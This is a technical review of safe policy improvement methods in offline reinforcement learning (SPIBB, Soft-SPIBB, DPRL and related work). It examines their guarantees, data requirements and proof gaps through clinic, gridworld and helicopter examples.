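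ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ].

The bracket is the improvement the estimated model predicts. It is never negative, because SPIBB picks the best allowed policy in M̂ and the baseline is itself allowed. If the predicted improvement exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real gain. The same reasoning applies to any other comparator in the allowed set, but not to one outside the set.

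### When another policy collected the log

A footnote in the appendix requires trajectories "generated under policy π_b, so that the options are consistent with the dataset". Without this, N(x, a) still counts how often an option's first action appears in the dataset, including cases where the rest of the option was not followed.

A variation on the clinic example shows what can then go wrong. Suppose mild patients can also go to a specialist, who cures 75 percent of them and sends none back. The policy to beat refers every mild patient and would give the alternative drug to any severe one, so it is worth 0.75. The log comes from a different clinic, which referred 1,000 mild patients and gave another 1,000 the standard drug. Of the patients given the drug, 400 returned. At the second visit, 399 of them received the standard drug again, and one received the alternative and recovered.

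With N∧ = 10, referral and the standard drug are both well observed for mild patients. For severe patients, SPIBB copies the alternative drug from the baseline, and the estimated model gives it a value of 1 because of that one recovery. Treating a mild patient then appears to be worth 0.6 + 0.36 × 1 = 0.96, so SPIBB stops the referrals. The true value of its policy is 0.672, which is 0.078 less than the baseline. A threshold of 500 produces the same policy because the standard drug has 1,000 observations at the first visit, even though the log contains the full sequence of standard drug followed by alternative drug only once.

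The baseline's own log would almost certainly have prevented this mistake. If the baseline refers every mild patient, its log contains no mild patient on the standard drug, and SPIBB has to keep referring them. If the baseline had treated 1,000 mild patients with the standard drug, about 400 would have returned and all of them would have received the alternative. About 80 of those 400 would have recovered, which would have shown that the alternative has a low success rate.

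Copying an uncertain action from the baseline therefore does not cancel the error in its estimate. The new policy may reach that action much more often than the baseline does, so the error affects the comparison between them. When the baseline collected the log, enough observations of the route to an uncertain action also mean observations of that action's outcomes, in proportion to how often the baseline takes it.

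In a Markov decision process the next state depends only on the current state x and the action a, so the one-step estimates do not depend on who chose the action. For example, 1,000 observations of a drug are equally informative whether one clinic or ten prescribed it. This assumes that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If physicians gave the alternative drug mainly to patients who looked strong, and did not record that impression, the success rate estimated from the log would be too high no matter how many patients the log contained.

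With enough data everywhere, one-step estimates are sufficient. Using an earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues, Laroche and colleagues show that plain optimization satisfies the safety criterion if every state-action pair has at least

8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln( 2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ )

observations. Nothing in this condition refers to the policy behind the log. But it applies to every pair, including those that no sensible policy would ever use. In all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, the least-observed pair would have pushed the error term in the earlier theorem to its maximum of 2. SPIBB replaces the count of the least-observed pair with a threshold that the user chooses, at the price of needing the baseline's own data.

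### How many observations the theorem requires

Take a problem the size of the gridworld, with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and returns of at most 1. The logarithm is

ln( 2 × 25 × 4 × 2²⁵ / 0.05 ) = 25.62,

and 4V_max/(1 − γ) is 80. The first term of ζ is therefore 80 × √(51.25/N∧). To bring it down to 0.1, N∧ has to be 51.25 × 800², or about 33 million. SPIBB could then change the policy only among actions that each occur 33 million times in the same state.

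At N∧ = 20, a threshold that worked well in the experiments, the first term is 80 × √2.56, or about 128. No policy in this problem can lose more than 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out any possible loss. The predicted improvement is also at most 1, too small to offset the first term. The first term falls to 1 only at about 328,000 observations per pair.

The proof also requires an impractical amount of data for the clinic, which has two drugs and four states, counting recovery and transfer to hospital. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = δ = 0.05, it would require data on about 11 million severe patients given the alternative drug. If one patient in a thousand fits that description, the log would have to cover 11 billion patients, which is more than the world's population.

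Halving the allowed loss quadruples the number of observations required. Halving 1 − γ with V_max fixed, which means looking twice as far ahead, also quadruples it. Laroche and colleagues regard this quadratic growth as an advantage over importance sampling, for which the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with trajectory length. Reducing the failure probability δ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the count by only 9 percent. A predicted improvement has a larger effect. If SPIBB's policy is predicted to be 0.2 better than the baseline, which is the full distance from baseline to optimum in the gridworld, about 8.2 million observations are enough to guarantee no loss.

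Much of the data requirement comes from worst-case reasoning. The proof allows for every option having the largest possible error, in the most harmful direction, at every step. It also adds the errors of the two policies, even though they behave alike in many states and share many errors. Measuring the performance of a single policy takes far less data. By the Hoeffding formula from the clinic example, the returns of 738 trajectories are enough to estimate the baseline's performance to within 0.05.

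Laroche and colleagues suspect that the factor 2 in the performance inequality is unnecessary, though they have not proved it. Without it, the 33 million would fall to 8.2 million, the same count that the earlier theorem requires for every pair.

At practical thresholds, the evidence for SPIBB's safety is entirely experimental. The theorem shows that safety does not require good data on every action and that the loss shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises, but it cannot help a user choose between thresholds of 10 and 20.

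### A test with randomly collected data

Laroche and colleagues call the requirement on the log a limiting factor. To test SPIBB without it, they ran the algorithm on the uniformly random gridworld logs described earlier and let it copy the same baseline.

With random data and the threshold N∧ set to 20, both versions of SPIBB still clearly beat the competing methods in the worst 1 percent of runs. They were not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or lower and the log held 20 trajectories or fewer. The provably safe version, Π_b-SPIBB, did slightly better than the relaxed version, reversing the earlier order. Laroche and colleagues explain that the relaxed version had benefited from a bias in the old logs, because the baseline tends to take better actions than average. An action that the baseline favors is a reasonable choice even with few observations, but random data lack this bias.

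Subtracting a penalty for rarely tried actions no longer improved on plain optimization, presumably because a random policy leaves few actions rarely tried. Thomas and colleagues' method, which relies on importance weights, also had more difficulty improving on the baseline.

This violates the assumption only mildly. In a small grid, a uniformly random policy visits every cell and tries every action, so its data cover everything the baseline's own data would have covered, and more. It also takes more steps to reach the goal, so a log with the same number of trajectories probably contains more transitions. The referral example fails because its log lacks this coverage, since the other clinic almost never did what the baseline would do at a second visit. The experiment does not test a log of that kind.

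### The mistake in Soft-SPIBB's proof

Nadjahi and colleagues' safety theorem for Soft-SPIBB assumes a limit on how fast uncertainty grows along a trajectory. On average, the error of the next state-action pair under the baseline must be at most κ times the error of the current pair, for some κ below 1/γ. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that this assumption generally fails.

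The counterexample has one starting state with a single action, which leads with equal probability to one of n final states. If the log contains 100 visits to the starting state and n = 2, each final state has about 50. The error is proportional to 1/√N, so it grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.414. With γ = 0.95, the assumption permits a factor of less than 1.053. In general, the error in this example grows by a factor of at least √n for any log that contains every state. Two final states are therefore enough to break the assumption for any γ above 0.707.

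The problem also arises outside specially built examples. Scholl and colleagues checked the random decision processes on which Nadjahi and colleagues had tested their method, and found no baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption for all state-action pairs when the discount factor was above 0.6. Nadjahi and colleagues had used 0.95 in their experiments.

Nadjahi and colleagues also had a second theorem that avoids the assumption, but it applies only to policies with an extra property that Soft-SPIBB does not enforce. In every state, the new policy's actions must have at least as high an average value as the baseline's, when those values are the ones the actions have under the baseline. Scholl and colleagues corrected this theorem and added the property to the algorithm as a further constraint:

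Σₐ π(a | x) Q̂(x, a) ≥ Σₐ π_b(a | x) Q̂(x, a).

Here Q̂(x, a) is the average logged return after action a in state x. Nadjahi and colleagues had computed these values from the estimated model. Their proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent bounded quantities, but values computed from a model are not such averages.

The corrected proof starts with the case where the new policy makes one decision, in state x, and the baseline makes all later ones. The true gain from that decision is Σₐ (π(a | x) − π_b(a | x)) Q(x, a), where Q is the baseline's true value function. The added constraint keeps the estimated gain from being negative, and the budget limits the estimation error to ε·V_max, so the true gain is at least −ε·V_max. The discounted sum of these gains over the states that the new policy visits is exactly the difference in performance between the two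 policies, so the total loss is at most ε·V_max/(1 − γ).

The repaired method, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, also needs data collected by the baseline, because the average return after an action estimates the baseline's value only if the baseline made the decisions that followed. The theorem further assumes that the returns for each state-action pair are independent, although two visits to the same pair in one trajectory share all the rewards after the second visit.

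This bound requires less data than SPIBB's because it concerns one number per state-action pair instead of a whole distribution, which removes the factor 2^|X|. In the problem with 25 states, an allowed loss of 0.1 corresponds to ε = 0.005. Moving all the probability in a state from one action to another then takes about 2.7 million observations of each action, compared with 33 million under SPIBB's theorem.

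The experiments again used settings far outside this range. On the random processes, Scholl and colleagues obtained their best results with ε = 2 and δ = 1. With these values, the bound allows a loss of 40 when returns are at most 1, and its guaranteed probability of holding is zero. The repaired method performed only slightly worse on average than the original at these settings, so the extra constraint reduces performance only slightly. In the extended version of the paper, Scholl and colleagues tested the bounds of all the provably safe algorithms and concluded that these bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data.

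### Tighter bounds

Most of SPIBB's data requirement comes from the factor 2^|X|, which contributes 17.3 of the 25.6 in the logarithm. This factor allows for an action that could lead to any state, but a move in the gridworld leads to at most four states. Wienhöft and colleagues remove the factor without needing to know which transitions are possible.

They replace each transition with a chain of yes-or-no questions. A roll of a die, for instance, can become the question whether it shows a one, then, if not, whether it shows a two, and so on. In the decision process, each question is an extra state with a single action, no reward and no discounting. Every original transition keeps its probability and every policy keeps its performance, but no step now has more than two outcomes. The extra states raise the total to at most |X|²|A|, which adds little because the number of states otherwise enters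 only through the logarithm. The required count becomes

N∧ = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln( 8 |X|² |A|² / δ ).

The chain is used only in the proof, so SPIBB itself does not change. A second version of the bound treats each question as the toss of a biased coin. With a uniform prior over the bias, the beta distribution gives a narrower interval than the general inequality does. The table shows the number of observations per pair needed for a first term of 0.1, with 4 actions and the other values as before.

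| States | Original bound | Two-outcome bound | Beta-distribution bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 million | 18 million | 13 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 22 million | 17 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 28 million | 22 million |

The saving is modest for the gridworld and large for bigger problems, because the original bound grows in proportion to the number of states, while the new ones grow only with the logarithm of that number. Even so, Wienhöft and colleagues describe the amount of data still required as infeasible in practice.

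The new bounds also depend on a doubtful step. The proof uses the options of Laroche and colleagues but bounds the error of each option as if the option were a single step with two outcomes. An option can pass through several questions and uncertain actions before it ends, and it may end in any of many states. The proof includes no argument that the two-outcome bound still applies.

Wienhöft and colleagues picked a threshold by hand, computed the ζ that the original theorem gives for it, and found the lower thresholds that give the same ζ under the new bounds. By the formulas above, a threshold of 20 becomes about 11. On the gridworld, SPIBB with the beta-distribution threshold began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. But ζ is around 128 at such thresholds, so both settings have the same empty guarantee. The experiment confirms that SPIBB learns faster with a lower threshold,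 but that does not depend on the new theorem.

### Sharing data between similar actions

Knowing something about the environment can reduce the data needed much further. In 2025, Engelen and colleagues considered problems in which several state-action pairs share the same unknown transition probabilities. On a frozen lake, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every tile. Their method, parametric SPIBB, pools the observations of these pairs, both to estimate the probabilities and to decide whether a pair reaches the threshold. If 30 pairs share one distribution and each occurs 10 times, each counts as having 300 observations.

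They also remove actions that cannot be optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. For each state, they compute the return the best policy would get if every transition went as badly as possible. If an action's return is lower than that even when every transition goes as well as possible, no optimal policy uses that action. This step needs no data, only knowledge of the rewards and which transitions can occur.

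Engelen and colleagues ran 1,024 repetitions on each of five problems, mostly with N∧ = 200. How much pooling and removing actions helped depended heavily on the problem. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on the gridworld and on a rock-paper-scissors game against a biased opponent. Removing actions gave a similar reduction on a taxi problem and a Pac-Man maze, but had no effect on the other three problems.

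With pooling, some runs on three of the problems ended below the baseline, and the losses were more severe than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues explain that one wrong estimate now affects many state-action pairs. A higher threshold reduced the losses and kept most of the saving. They add that all losses stayed within the allowed ζ. But ζ was about 2,895 for the taxi problem, so staying within it is weak evidence of safety.

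They argue that SPIBB's proof still holds because pooling only merges identical experiments. This is true of single steps, whose outcomes do not depend on where the action was taken or who took it. But an option also includes the uncertain actions that follow, and these can differ between two pairs with identical transition probabilities. A rarely used action can therefore pass the threshold because of observations pooled from other pairs, while the log holds only one or two examples of what follows it. This is the same gap as in the referral example, and here it can occur even when the baseline collected every trajectory.

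## When the data-collecting policy is not known

SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities, but the clinic's records show only which drug each patient received, not how likely the physician was to choose the other one. The whole log still comes from one policy, which is also the baseline to improve on, and only its probabilities are missing. The analyst can estimate them from the log or use a method that works without them.

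### Counting the baseline's choices

In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes replace the unknown baseline with

π̂_b(a | x) = N(x, a) / N(x),

where N(x) is the number of logged decisions in state x. In a state that never occurs in the log, every action gets the same probability, 1/|A|. SPIBB or Soft-SPIBB then runs as before, with π̂_b in place of π_b. No other policy makes the logged choices more probable, though when several policies contributed to the log, the ratio describes only their combined behavior.

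In the clinic's log, 1 of 400 severe patients received the alternative drug, so the estimate happens to be exact. About 37 percent of such logs would contain no severe patient who received that drug, so the estimated probability would be zero. That error is harmless, because switching one severe patient in 400 from one drug to the other changes the clinic's performance by only 0.00027.

Rarely visited states are a bigger problem. If a state occurs once in the data, the estimated baseline gives all the probability to the logged action, even if the true baseline chooses among four actions at random. SPIBB then copies the estimated probabilities, because every action's count in that state is below the threshold.

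The log contains no information about unseen states, and the uniform choice there is only a convention. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) describes a related difficulty that Kosiorek encountered in 2020 when testing SPIBB on a simulated steel plant. The baseline was a hand-written rule for launching ladles of metal. SPIBB improved the yield and reduced idle time, but the rule covered only the states it led to, so even a small change of policy could put the plant in a state where nobody had specified what to do.

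### The extra loss

Suppose an algorithm satisfies the safety criterion with allowed loss ζ and failure probability δ when it uses the true baseline. According to Simão and colleagues, the same algorithm with the estimate satisfies the criterion, still measured against the true baseline, with an allowed loss of

ζ̂ = ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3|X||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N )

and a failure probability of δ + 2δ′. Here N is the number of trajectories, and the user chooses δ′.

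With 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, the extra loss is 40 × √(307/N), where N is the number of trajectories. At 2,000 trajectories, the largest log in their experiments on finite processes, this is 15.7, although no policy in this problem can lose more than 1. It falls to 0.1 only at about 49 million trajectories. SPIBB's own error term also requires a lot of data, about 56 million observations per state-action pair to reach 0.1 when δ = 0.05.

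For the clinic, with four states, two drugs and 1,000 patients, the bound allows an extra loss of 2.8. This is about 10,000 times the actual effect of misjudging one severe patient in 400. Much of the difference arises because the proof multiplies the error in the visit frequencies by the largest possible reward, as if every visit could earn it.

No setting of SPIBB or Soft-SPIBB removes the extra loss. With N∧ = ∞ or ε = 0, the algorithm returns the estimated baseline unchanged, and that estimate may be worse than the true baseline. Simão and colleagues point out that the guarantee must include a term for this loss. Otherwise, an analyst could claim that an optimal policy had produced an empty log and obtain a guarantee of matching that policy.

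The term depends on the number of trajectories because decisions within a trajectory are not independent. A single million-step trajectory that turns left at the start may allow a very precise estimate of the baseline's behavior on the left, but it contains no data on what the baseline does after turning right. The term also grows with the square root of the number of actions, whereas SPIBB's own error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Not knowing the baseline therefore does more harm in problems with many actions.

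### Two steps that lack a proof

To derive the theorem, Simão and colleagues split the comparison with the true baseline into two parts:

ρ(π, M*) − ρ(π_b, M*) = [ ρ(π, M*) − ρ(π̂_b, M*) ] + [ ρ(π̂_b, M*) − ρ(π_b, M*) ].

The first bracket is the new policy's gain over the estimated baseline, and the second is the gap between the estimated baseline and the true baseline. Both parts of the argument include an informal step.

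For the first bracket, they apply SPIBB's guarantee as if π̂_b had generated the log. They argue that this is justified because π̂_b was more likely than the true baseline to produce the log. But SPIBB's guarantee limits how often a log from a baseline fixed in advance leads to a bad result. High likelihood does not extend that guarantee to π̂_b, which was fitted to the log afterwards.

For example, in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads differs from the true probability of one half about 97.5 percent of the time. Suppose we estimate that probability as the observed share of heads, which is the value that makes the observed result most likely. The share of heads then always equals the estimated probability, so the statement that the two differ is always false for the estimate, even though it holds about 97.5 percent of the time for the true probability.

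The gap probably does little harm to SPIBB. In frequently visited states, both the estimated and true baselines rarely take the uncertain actions, so errors in those actions' values have little effect. One way to prove this would be to use a bound that covers every policy the fit could produce, but that would require more data.

For the second bracket, Simão and colleagues compare how often the true and estimated baselines visit each state-action pair by comparing each baseline with the visits in the log. Because the true baseline generated the log, a standard inequality limits the distance between them. For the estimated baseline π̂_b, they rely on a "positive correlation". They argue that, because they fitted π̂_b to this log, it must be closer to it than to an independent log of the same size, so the same limit applies.

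This is plausible, and it is true of the clinic, where the estimated baseline's visits are never further from the log than the true baseline's, but it does not hold for every process. Suppose a hospital gives each patient treatment A or B with equal probability. Everyone on A then moves to long-term care, and each patient on B does so with probability one half. In a log of 1,000 patients, 520 receive A and 480 receive B, of whom 230 move to long-term care instead of the expected 240. These deviations cancel, so the log shows 750 patients in long-term care, as the true policy implies. The estimated policy gives A to 52 percent of patients and so implies 760. If long-term care lasts for many steps, this error recurs at every step, and the estimated policy ends up further from the log than the true one.

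The theorem needs a weaker claim, that large distances are no more common for the estimated baseline than its limit allows. This claim may well be true, but Simão and colleagues do not prove it. Simão repeats both informal steps in his dissertation.

The method in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) assumes a reference policy that the user can query in any state, and uses the same count-based estimate when there is none. Wei and colleagues are more optimistic about the estimate's error, which they state is at most of the order |X|/N, where N is the size of the dataset. They cite earlier work on imitation for this bound instead of proving it.

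When the baseline randomizes, a bound on the performance gap that shrinks with 1/N cannot hold for every log, though it would be far tighter than one that shrinks with 1/√N. With one state, two equally likely actions and 1,000 observations, the estimated probability of an action is typically wrong by about 0.016, whereas |X|/N is 0.001. If one action gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, the estimated policy's performance differs from the baseline's by the same 0.016. These errors cancel over many logs, but an organisation has only one.

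### An estimate that beats the truth

Simão and colleagues tested the estimate on the random decision processes from the SPIBB experiments, using a strong baseline (η = 0.9), logs of 10 to 2,000 trajectories, and 250,000 runs per setting. On small logs, the estimated baseline did slightly worse than the true one on average and much worse in the worst 1 percent of runs. The average gap disappeared quickly as the logs grew.

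Surprisingly, both algorithms did better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one, slightly for SPIBB and more noticeably for Soft-SPIBB. Simão and colleagues attribute this to random variation in the estimate, which helps more than it hurts. The algorithm benefits in states where the estimated baseline takes the best action more often than the true one does. Where the estimated baseline takes a bad action more often, the algorithm can choose a route that avoids the state.

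A selection effect may also contribute in SPIBB's case. An action can fall below the threshold because the baseline happened to choose it less often than expected. Such an action's share of the log tends to be lower than its true probability, which leaves more probability for the best well-observed action.

Despite the better average, the worst 1 percent of SPIBB's runs with few trajectories were about as bad as those of the estimated baseline itself. They matched the results with the true baseline only at around 100 trajectories. Even so, copying the estimated baseline unchanged was much safer than plain optimization or the reward-adjusted method, whose worst runs were far lower. For a weak baseline (η = 0.1), Simão reports that all the algorithms improved reliably, with a small shortfall in SPIBB's worst runs when there were few trajectories.

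### Cloning a pilot

On the helicopter task, where exact counts are useless, the researchers tried two estimates of the baseline policy. The first divides each action's similarity-weighted count, taken from SPIBB-DQN, by the total for all nine actions. The second is behavioral cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict the pilot's action from the state. The network trains on 80 percent of the log, and the researchers keep the version that predicts best on the remaining 20 percent.

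The experiment used 1,000 generated logs of each size. The table shows how often each method produced a policy that performed better than the true baseline's average of 2.27.

| Method and baseline | Better than baseline, 3,000 transitions | Average | Better than baseline, 10,000 transitions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB, neural estimate | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
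| SPIBB, count estimate | 51.4% | 2.23 | 93.0% | 2.75 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100.0% | 3.54 |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural estimate | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
| Soft-SPIBB, count estimate | 78.5% | 2.66 | 98.0% | 3.45 |
| Reward-adjusted, no baseline | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| Double DQN, no baseline | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

The drop from 92.8 to 58.2 percent came from the neural clone's poor performance. With 3,000 transitions, the clone averaged only 1.47, which is 0.80 below the real pilot. SPIBB gained 0.82 over the clone, more than the 0.58 it gained when given the true baseline, but nearly all of this went into making up for the clone's deficit. With 10,000 transitions, the deficit fell to 0.39 and SPIBB's gain rose to 1.09. SPIBB's gain over the clone is the first bracket of the theorem and the clone's deficit is the second, and on this task the deficit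 explains the poor results on small logs.

Soft-SPIBB did better. With 10,000 transitions, its average was higher with the count-based clone than with the neural one, even though the count-based clone itself performed worse (1.26 against 1.88). Simão and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates an inaccurate baseline. The quality of the estimate still mattered in the worst runs. The 1 percent quantile, the level that all but the worst 1 percent of runs exceed, was 2.82 with the true baseline, 2.47 with the neural clone and 2.09 with the count-based one.

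With 10,000 transitions, the reward-adjusted method, which uses no baseline, performed better on average than SPIBB with a neural clone. But its 1 percent quantile was 0.23, compared with 2.15 for SPIBB. A user who can deploy only one policy therefore has good reason to prefer SPIBB with the clone.

The helicopter is also a favorable case for cloning because its pilot is a neural network whose value estimates, as Simão explains, determine the probability of each action. Another network can imitate such a policy fairly well because similar states produce similar probabilities. A physician's decisions may be harder to imitate because they may change abruptly at a particular test result or depend on something the record omits.

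Some papers claim improvement only over the clone. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) starts from a cloned policy and improves it in small steps. The paper states that "improving the behavior policy" means improving on the estimated policy, because the true one is unknown. On the helicopter task, a policy could beat the neural clone trained on the small logs by 50 percent and still fall short of the pilot.

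The bound includes a penalty for the mismatch between the clone and the data. The penalty is proportional to the average of 1 − π̂_b(a | x) over the logged decisions, multiplied by the largest change to the policy in any state. This average reflects the baseline's randomness as well as the clone's errors. If a baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability, a perfect clone gives each logged action a probability of one half, so the average stays at one half however large the log becomes.

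### Leaving the decision to the physician

SPIBB needs an estimate of the baseline policy because its output has to choose an action in every state. If physicians stay in charge, the software can return the difficult decisions to them. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a method called Decision Points RL (DPRL). Where the log contains no good evidence for a change, DPRL outputs "defer", and the physician decides as before. This reproduces the baseline exactly in those states, even though the baseline policy is unknown.

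For finite problems, DPRL works as follows.

1. For each state, average the returns that followed the first visit in each trajectory. This gives V̂(x). Do the same for each state-action pair to get Q̂(x, a).
2. Accept an action if it has at least N∧ observations and Q̂(x, a) ≥ V̂(x), so that it did at least as well as the physicians' usual mix of actions.
3. Treat every state with an accepted action as a decision point, and defer in all other states.
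4. Build a smaller process from the decision points alone. Each transition runs from one decision point to the next in the log, however many steps lie between them, and includes the discounted rewards along the way.
5. Use policy iteration to choose the best accepted action at every decision point.

In the clinic with N∧ = 10, the standard drug passes the test for mild patients. For severe patients, its average is 0.501, just below the state's average of 0.5025, which includes the patient who recovered on the alternative drug. The standard drug therefore fails the test, and the alternative has too few observations, so DPRL defers. If that patient had not recovered, DPRL would have recommended the standard drug for every severe patient, a real improvement of 0.00027.

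Averaging returns also helps when a common action leads to many rare states. Sharma and colleagues constructed an example in which the best first action leads to a "forest" of good states, each of which appears only a few times in the log. PQI, a method that lowers the value of poorly observed states, avoided this action even with fairly large logs. DPRL does not need a reliable estimate for each of these states, because the log contains many returns for the first action.

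According to their theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π, M*) − ρ(π_b, M*) ≥ −(V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (1/N∧) · ln( C / δ ) ),

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ observations. The proof uses the fact that the new policy differs from the baseline only where it takes an accepted action. Such an action looked no worse than the baseline in the log, so its true disadvantage can't exceed the estimation error. The limit on the total loss then follows as in the repaired version of Soft-SPIBB.

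In the problem with 25 states and 4 actions, C is at most 100. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, limiting the loss to 0.1 takes about 304,000 observations per state-action pair, compared with 33 million for SPIBB and 2.7 million for the repaired Soft-SPIBB. At N∧ = 20, the setting that Sharma and colleagues used on their own gridworld, the bound on the loss in this problem is still about 12, while returns are at most 1.

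The proof has two minor flaws. Its last line contains 1/(2N∧), but the line before gives 1/N∧. It also counts only the pairs that reached the threshold, even though the logged data determine which pairs those are. Counting all pairs would avoid this problem and change the result little, because the count appears inside a logarithm. The figure of 304,000 already counts all pairs.

Like the repaired Soft-SPIBB, DPRL relies on averages of logged returns, so it still needs data collected by the baseline. The physicians also have to remain available after deployment so that the software can defer to them. A company that wants to replace all its telephone operators could not meet this requirement.

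Sharma and colleagues tested DPRL on a 10 × 10 grid with a "careless expert", who acts optimally except in a few states, where he picks the worst action 90 percent of the time. Across 500 logs of each size, DPRL matched the other methods on average and did better in the worst 5 percent of runs. SPIBB's worst runs got worse when it had to use an estimated baseline, as they had on small logs from the random processes.

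For continuous states, DPRL counts the logged states within a chosen distance instead of exact matches, and it looks only one decision ahead. Sharma and colleagues applied this version to intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The physicians chose among 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and the training log covered about 29,000 decisions for 500 patients. With N∧ = 50, DPRL deferred in more than 95 percent of cases. A physician could review its few recommendations far more easily than a complete new policy. DPRL was also the only method compared whose estimated performance exceeded that of the physicians.

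That last result is an estimate from past records, since nobody treated patients according to the new policy. The estimate again requires the physicians' policy. DPRL defers to the physicians on most decisions, and there the new and old probabilities cancel in the importance weight. At a decision point, however, the weight depends on the physicians' probability of choosing the recommended treatment, which hospital records do not contain.

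As an alternative, Sharma and colleagues suggest a silent trial, in which the software makes recommendations that nobody follows while physicians treat patients as usual. Such a trial would show how often the software and the physicians disagree, and how the physicians act where the software defers. It would not show what happens to a patient who receives a recommended treatment that the physician would not have chosen.

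## When several unknown policies collected the data

Many logs come from more than one policy. In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) point out that patients often see several doctors or health centers with different policies. They add that the usual test datasets for offline reinforcement learning come from a mixture of experts or from the successive policies of a learning algorithm. Yet most work on safe policy improvement, including work by Engelen and colleagues, assumes a single policy.

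Suppose the clinic's log combines data from two groups of physicians, and each group treated 500 patients. One group gives the alternative drug at the first visit and the standard drug at the second, and the other group does the reverse. The chances of recovery are the same as before, and for simplicity the recovery rates in the log match them exactly.

| Group | First visit | Recovered | Returned | Second visit | Recovered | Performance |
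|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative-first | alternative | 250 | 250 | standard | 125 | 0.725 |
| Standard-first | standard | 300 | 200 | alternative | 40 | 0.672 |

The records contain states, drugs and outcomes, but not the group that treated each patient.

### Signs of more than one policy

If a single policy without memory made every decision, the action would depend only on the current state. Once the analyst knows the state, neither the date nor the patient's earlier treatment should help to predict the action, and it is easy to test whether either does.

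The analyst uses dates to compare how often each action occurs in the same state early and late in the log. If 10 of the first 200 severe patients received the alternative drug and 60 of the last 200 did, the share rose from 5 to 30 percent. This 25-point increase is more than six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Two groups working at the same time produce no such trend, but their choices are correlated within each trajectory. Of the 450 severe patients in the table, 250 (56 percent) received the standard drug. Under a single memoryless policy, this share would be about the same whichever drug the patient had received first. In the log, it is 100 percent for patients who started on the alternative and zero for the others.

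When there are many states and the patterns are weaker, the analyst can use a shuffling test. The analyst randomly shuffles the current actions among all trajectories that are in the same state at the same step, measures how strongly they correlate with the earlier actions, and repeats this a thousand times. If the correlation in the real log exceeds nearly all the shuffled results, a single memoryless policy is unlikely to have produced the log.

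A single policy can also produce such a correlation. For example, one physician who chooses the first drug by a coin toss and switches after a failure would produce the same log as the two groups. The physicians may also have reacted to something the log omits, such as how ill a patient looked. This is a more serious problem because it can distort the estimated effects of the drugs.

If the records identify their sources, the analyst can check for this problem directly. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) assumes that a demonstrator's identity affects the next observation only through the action. In the clinic, this would mean severe patients on the standard drug recover equally often in both groups. If 60 percent recovered in one group and 40 percent in the other, with 200 patients each, the groups probably treated different kinds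 of patients or differed in some other way missing from the log. Equal rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because all the physicians might rely on the same unrecorded clue.

If the trajectories aren't labeled by policy, a statistical model can suggest how to group them. *Beyond Rewards* (2022), which studies multi-agent systems, assigns a hidden variable to each trajectory and fits policies that depend on it to maximize the probability of the logged trajectories. Trajectories with similar values of the variable may have come from the same policy.

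### Which policy is the one to beat?

Returns alone may not show that several policies collected the data. Suppose each trajectory returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the log contains 90 trajectories from a policy with an expected return of 0.2 and 10 from a policy with an expected return of 0.9. The weak policy contributes about 18 successes and the strong one about 9. A single policy with an expected return of 0.27 would also produce about 27 successes in 100 trajectories. Keeping only the successful trajectories would not isolate the strong policy, since about two thirds of them come from the weak one.

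When several policies collected the data, a guarantee to do no worse than "the policy that collected the data" is ambiguous. The comparison could be with the average of those policies, the best of them, or the policy the organisation uses now.

The average value of the sources is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27. Against this average, a new policy with a value of 0.30 counts as a safe improvement, although it is 0.60 worse than the best source. For this reason, Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, call such a guarantee loose when the average is low. The average also depends on how much data each source recorded. If the weak policy had recorded 900 trajectories instead of 90, the average, and therefore the standard for the new policy, would fall to 0.21.

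The average is useful because the analyst can estimate it without knowing which policy collected each trajectory. Hoeffding's inequality requires the returns to be independent and bounded, but not to come from the same policy. With 100 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.136.

The best of the data-collecting policies is a harder baseline to beat, but using it requires knowing which trajectories it produced. Even when the trajectories are labeled, ten of them give a margin of 0.43, so an observed average of 0.9 supports a lower bound of only 0.47. When many policies each contributed a few trajectories, luck is likely to have inflated the highest observed average, as it often inflates the value of the action that looks best in the estimated model.

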